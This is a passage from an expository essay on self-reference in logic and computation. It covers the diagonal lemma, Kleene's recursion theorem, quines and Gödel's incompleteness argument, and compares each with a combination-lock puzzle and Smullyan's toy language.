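1. If a formula A(x) has code a, let diag(a) be the code of A(a), the sentence we get by putting the numeral for a in place of x. For example, if "x is even" had code 40, diag(40) would be the code of "40 is even".
2. Let B(x) be the formula F(diag(x)). Arithmetic usually has no symbol for diag, so in full B(x) is "there is a v such that v = diag(x) and F(v)", with a longer formula in place of "v = diag(x)".
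3. Let b be the code of B(x), and let G be the sentence B(b).
4. By the definition of diag, diag(b) is the code of B(b), which is G. The theory can carry out this calculation and prove that it has only one result. Since G is F(diag(b)), the theory proves G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

This construction is not circular. Luo and Xu (2026) point out in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* that one writes the formula B(x) before substituting its code, so the proof never assumes that G already exists.

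Each part of the proof has a counterpart in the toy language and on the lock:

| Diagonal lemma | Toy language | Lock | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | φ | M | the property or operation we choose |
| diag | N | RVLV | combines an expression with its own quotation |
| B | φN | MRVLV | does both, one after the other |
| the code of B | `*φN*` | QMRVLVQ | quotes B |
| G | `φN*φN*` | MRVLVQMRVLVQ | B together with its own quotation |

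The one mismatch is that diag puts the quotation inside the formula, in place of x, while RVLV puts it at the end. Smullyan shows in a footnote that this makes little difference. Suppose the toy language had a sign D instead of N, such that if X names E, then DX names the result of replacing every x in E with the quotation of E. Then `D*Dx*` would name itself, because replacing the x in Dx with `*Dx*` gives `D*Dx*`.

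Many people find the textbook proof of the lemma hard to understand, even though it is short. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, quotes a logician who knows nobody with "a fully satisfying understanding" of why it works. A word is heterological if it doesn't describe itself, such as "long", which is a short word. Grelling's paradox arises when we try to decide whether "heterological" is heterological. The formula B(x) has a similar meaning, namely that applying the formula with code x to its own code gives a result with property F. If F could mean "is false", B would mean "heterological", and G would mean that "heterological" is heterological.

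### The recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences. *Algebra of Self-Expression* (Moss, 2023) states the theorem this way: for any program p with two inputs, there is a program q such that, for every r, running q on r gives the same result as running p on q and r. We can therefore write p as if its first input will be the text of the finished program q.

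Moss gives a short proof that begins with a program t. Given any program x, t writes out a new program without running x. The new program takes an input r, runs x on x, and then runs a given program p on the result and r.

Let q be t(t), the program that t writes when its input is its own text. When q gets an input r, it runs t on t, which gives q, and then runs p on q and r, as the theorem requires. Running some other program x on its own text might never finish, but t always finishes because it only writes a program.

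Kleene's original proof is closer to the diagonal lemma. It uses a program s that builds an input into another program. The program s(x, y) does on input z what x does on inputs y and z, so s(x, x) is x with its own text filled in, just as diag fills in a formula's own code. Kleene takes a program p′ that does on inputs x and r what p does on inputs s(x, x) and r, and lets q be s(p′, p′).

If we leave out r and let p simply return its input, the theorem gives a quine, a program that takes no input and outputs its own text. Moss gives an example in the programming language Lisp. It has the form `(H 'H)`, where H stands for this function:

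```
(lambda (x) (list x (list 'quote x)))
```

The apostrophe is Lisp's quotation mark. H takes any x and returns x followed by a quotation of x, so it computes a norm. The whole program applies H to a quotation of H, which makes it the Lisp version of `N*N*`.

### One construction for both results

Smullyan wrote about this connection himself in *Fixed points and self-reference* (1984). The journal received the paper on 15 May 1982, the year *The Lady or the Tiger?* came out. It derives Gödel's diagonal argument and a generalisation of the recursion theorem from a common construction. Its abstract fixed point theorem does not depend on the fields these results come from, and Smullyan describes it as perfectly comprehensible to non-specialists.

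Combinatory logic, a theory about applying things to one another, can express the pattern that the two proofs share very briefly. Moss uses this version to explain the short proof of the recursion theorem. Let a·b mean a applied to b. Suppose that for some operation f there is a t such that t·x = f(x·x) for every x. Substituting t for x gives t·t = f(t·t), so t·t is a fixed point of f.

The lock fits this pattern as well, if applying a to b means writing a followed by a quotation of b. The three cases differ in what replaces the equals sign:

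| | a·b | t | Link between t·x and f(x·x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | aQbQ | MRVLV | t·x is specially related to M(x·x) |
| Diagonal lemma | the formula a applied to b's code | B | the theory proves them equivalent |
| Recursion theorem | the output of program a on b | the program t above | both are programs that give the same results |

Other general treatments cover more results. For example, *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives the diagonal lemma, Gödel's theorem and a later strengthening of that theorem from a single scheme.

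### Are all quines the same?

Moss argues that the many quines programmers have written are all "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". The evidence is a classification of the quines in two very small systems.

The smaller system has an empty program, e, and a diagonal program, d. Programs can be combined in two ways: a + b runs a and then b, and a@b is the result of running a on b. For any program x, d@x is a program that writes x after whatever text it is given and then runs x on the whole text. A quine is a program t for which t@e = t. One example is d@d. Given no text, it writes d and then runs d on it, which gives d@d.

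Moss proves that the only other quine is e, using a counting argument like the one that gave the full list of self-related combinations. Every non-empty quine simplifies to d@u for some non-empty u, and running it on nothing gives u@u. Simplifying u@u never lowers the number of ds. If u contains k ds, then d@u contains 1 + k and u@u contains 2k, so 1 + k must be at least 2k. Hence k = 1 and u is d. The same argument shows that no two different programs can output each other and that longer loops are also impossible.

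The larger system adds a program w that only quotes: w@x is the program that writes x. Here d@x equals (w@x) + x, a quotation of x followed by x, which is the norm in the opposite order. There is still only one non-empty quine, but Moss finds exactly two pairs of programs that output each other, as well as loops of every length. One of the pairs, discovered by Moss's student Austin Slattery, has the same design as 3223 and 23223 on McCulloch's machine, where one program just quotes the other. If we keep w but remove d, no non-empty quines remain, just as property Q cannot make a self-related combination by itself.

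These results don't classify the quines of a full programming language. Both systems are much weaker than Lisp or Python, because a computer can always decide whether two expressions are equal. They also leave out quines that substitute text into a template, such as the Python examples Moss found online. Moss tried adding a program that runs any other program with no input, and found that simplification could then go on forever. Even the uniqueness of d@d is relative, since there are many ways to turn the same expression into a real program.

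Moss's systems have no operations for repeating or reversing text. The lock has both, and they allow a different design. Some of its solutions, such as VLVRQVLVRQQ, never form a norm, because the Q in the middle is already in the quoted part.

### Equal strings and equivalent sentences

RVLVQRVLVQ is specially related to itself, letter for letter. The diagonal lemma also contains an exact equality, since diag(b) is the code of G. But the lemma's conclusion concerns two different sentences, G and F(⌜G⌝), and the theory proves only that they have the same truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns that it can be misleading to say that G "says of itself" that it has property F.

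Two sentences can have the same truth value without being about the same thing, so a fixed point need not refer to itself. Suppose F(x) means "x is the code of a sentence". The theory proves 0 = 0 and also proves that 0 = 0 is a sentence, so it proves that the two claims are equivalent. This makes 0 = 0 a fixed point of F.

The recursion theorem has a similar gap. Weber's *The Recursion Theorem* states that for every computable function f that always gives an answer, there is a program code n such that the programs with codes n and f(n) compute the same function. The codes themselves may be different, and always are if f(n) = n + 1.

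In arithmetic, the gap depends partly on the choice of codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* notes that in the usual coding schemes, a sentence can't contain the numeral for its own code. Its code is larger than any number whose numeral appears in it, just as a quotation on the lock is always longer than the string it quotes. Kripke (2020), in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, avoids this limit with a nonstandard coding. Kripke first makes all the ordinary codes odd, which leaves the even numbers free, and the new scheme then allows a sentence to contain the numeral for its own code. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) contrasts "direct" self-reference with the "indirect" kind that the textbook lemma provides.

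### Property Sp and Gödel's argument

A fixed point alone doesn't make a theory incomplete. Smullyan shows this with the toy language by adding axioms and letting P mean "is provable", so that `φN*φN*` is true exactly when it is provable. If there are no axioms, nothing is provable and every sentence is false, including this one, so the system has no unprovable truths. Smullyan also gives a system with one axiom and one rule in which the sentence is both provable and true.

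The result changes if P means "is not provable". Suppose the system has a finite list of axioms and no rules of inference, so that only the axioms are provable. Then `φN*φN*` is true exactly when it isn't on the list. If we put it on the list, the system has a false axiom. If we leave it off, there is a truth that the system can't prove.

Gödel's theorem makes the same choice in arithmetic. Taking "is not provable" as F in the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to "G is not provable". Call a sentence refutable if the theory proves its negation. Buldt (2016), in *On fixed points, diagonalization, and self-reference*, sets out the rest of the proof in two short chains of reasoning, which establish that:

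- if G is provable, then G is refutable;
- if G is refutable, then G is provable.

If the theory proves G, that proof can be checked within the theory, so the theory also proves "G is provable", which is equivalent to the negation of G. If the theory proves the negation of G, it also proves "G is provable", and if that statement is correct, G has a proof. A consistent theory never proves both a sentence and its negation, so G is neither provable nor refutable.

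Gödel's argument has the same form as the argument about a self-related combination, with "provable" in place of "jams the lock" and "refutable" in place of "neutral". If the fixed point were in either class, it would also be in the other, and since nothing can be in both, it must be in neither. The arguments differ in where negation enters. Gödel puts "not" into F, while Craig's combination has no extra operators and relies on property Sp to switch the two classes.

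Craig also gets his assumptions for free, from Farkus's notes and the meaning of "neutral". In arithmetic, each step needs a justification:

| Step | What the lock relies on | What Gödel's argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| jams → neutral; provable → refutable | property Sp | the theory can confirm every actual proof |
| neutral → jams; refutable → provable | property Sp | if the theory proves "G is provable", G has a proof |
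| no overlap between the classes | the meaning of "neutral" | the theory is consistent |

Consistency is not enough for the middle row. Luo and Xu show why by adding the negation of G to the original theory. The new theory is consistent because the original one doesn't prove G. But the new theory proves the false statement that the original theory has a proof of G. In any model of the new theory, the code of this supposed proof is not an ordinary whole number.

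Gödel's argument therefore needs a stronger assumption, called 1-consistency. Roughly, the theory must never prove that a number with some checkable property exists when there is no such number. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser changed F so that consistency alone was enough. In his version, a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code.

Gödel's argument depends on a third class, just as the lock's does. The toy language has no such class, because its sentences are only ever true or false. If P meant "is a false sentence", `φN*φN*` would be true exactly when it was false, so Smullyan concludes that P can't have that meaning. The same reasoning gives Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences.

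If the theory is consistent, Gödel's sentence G is true, because it has no proof and is equivalent to the claim that it has none. This property has no counterpart on the lock, since combinations are neither true nor false.
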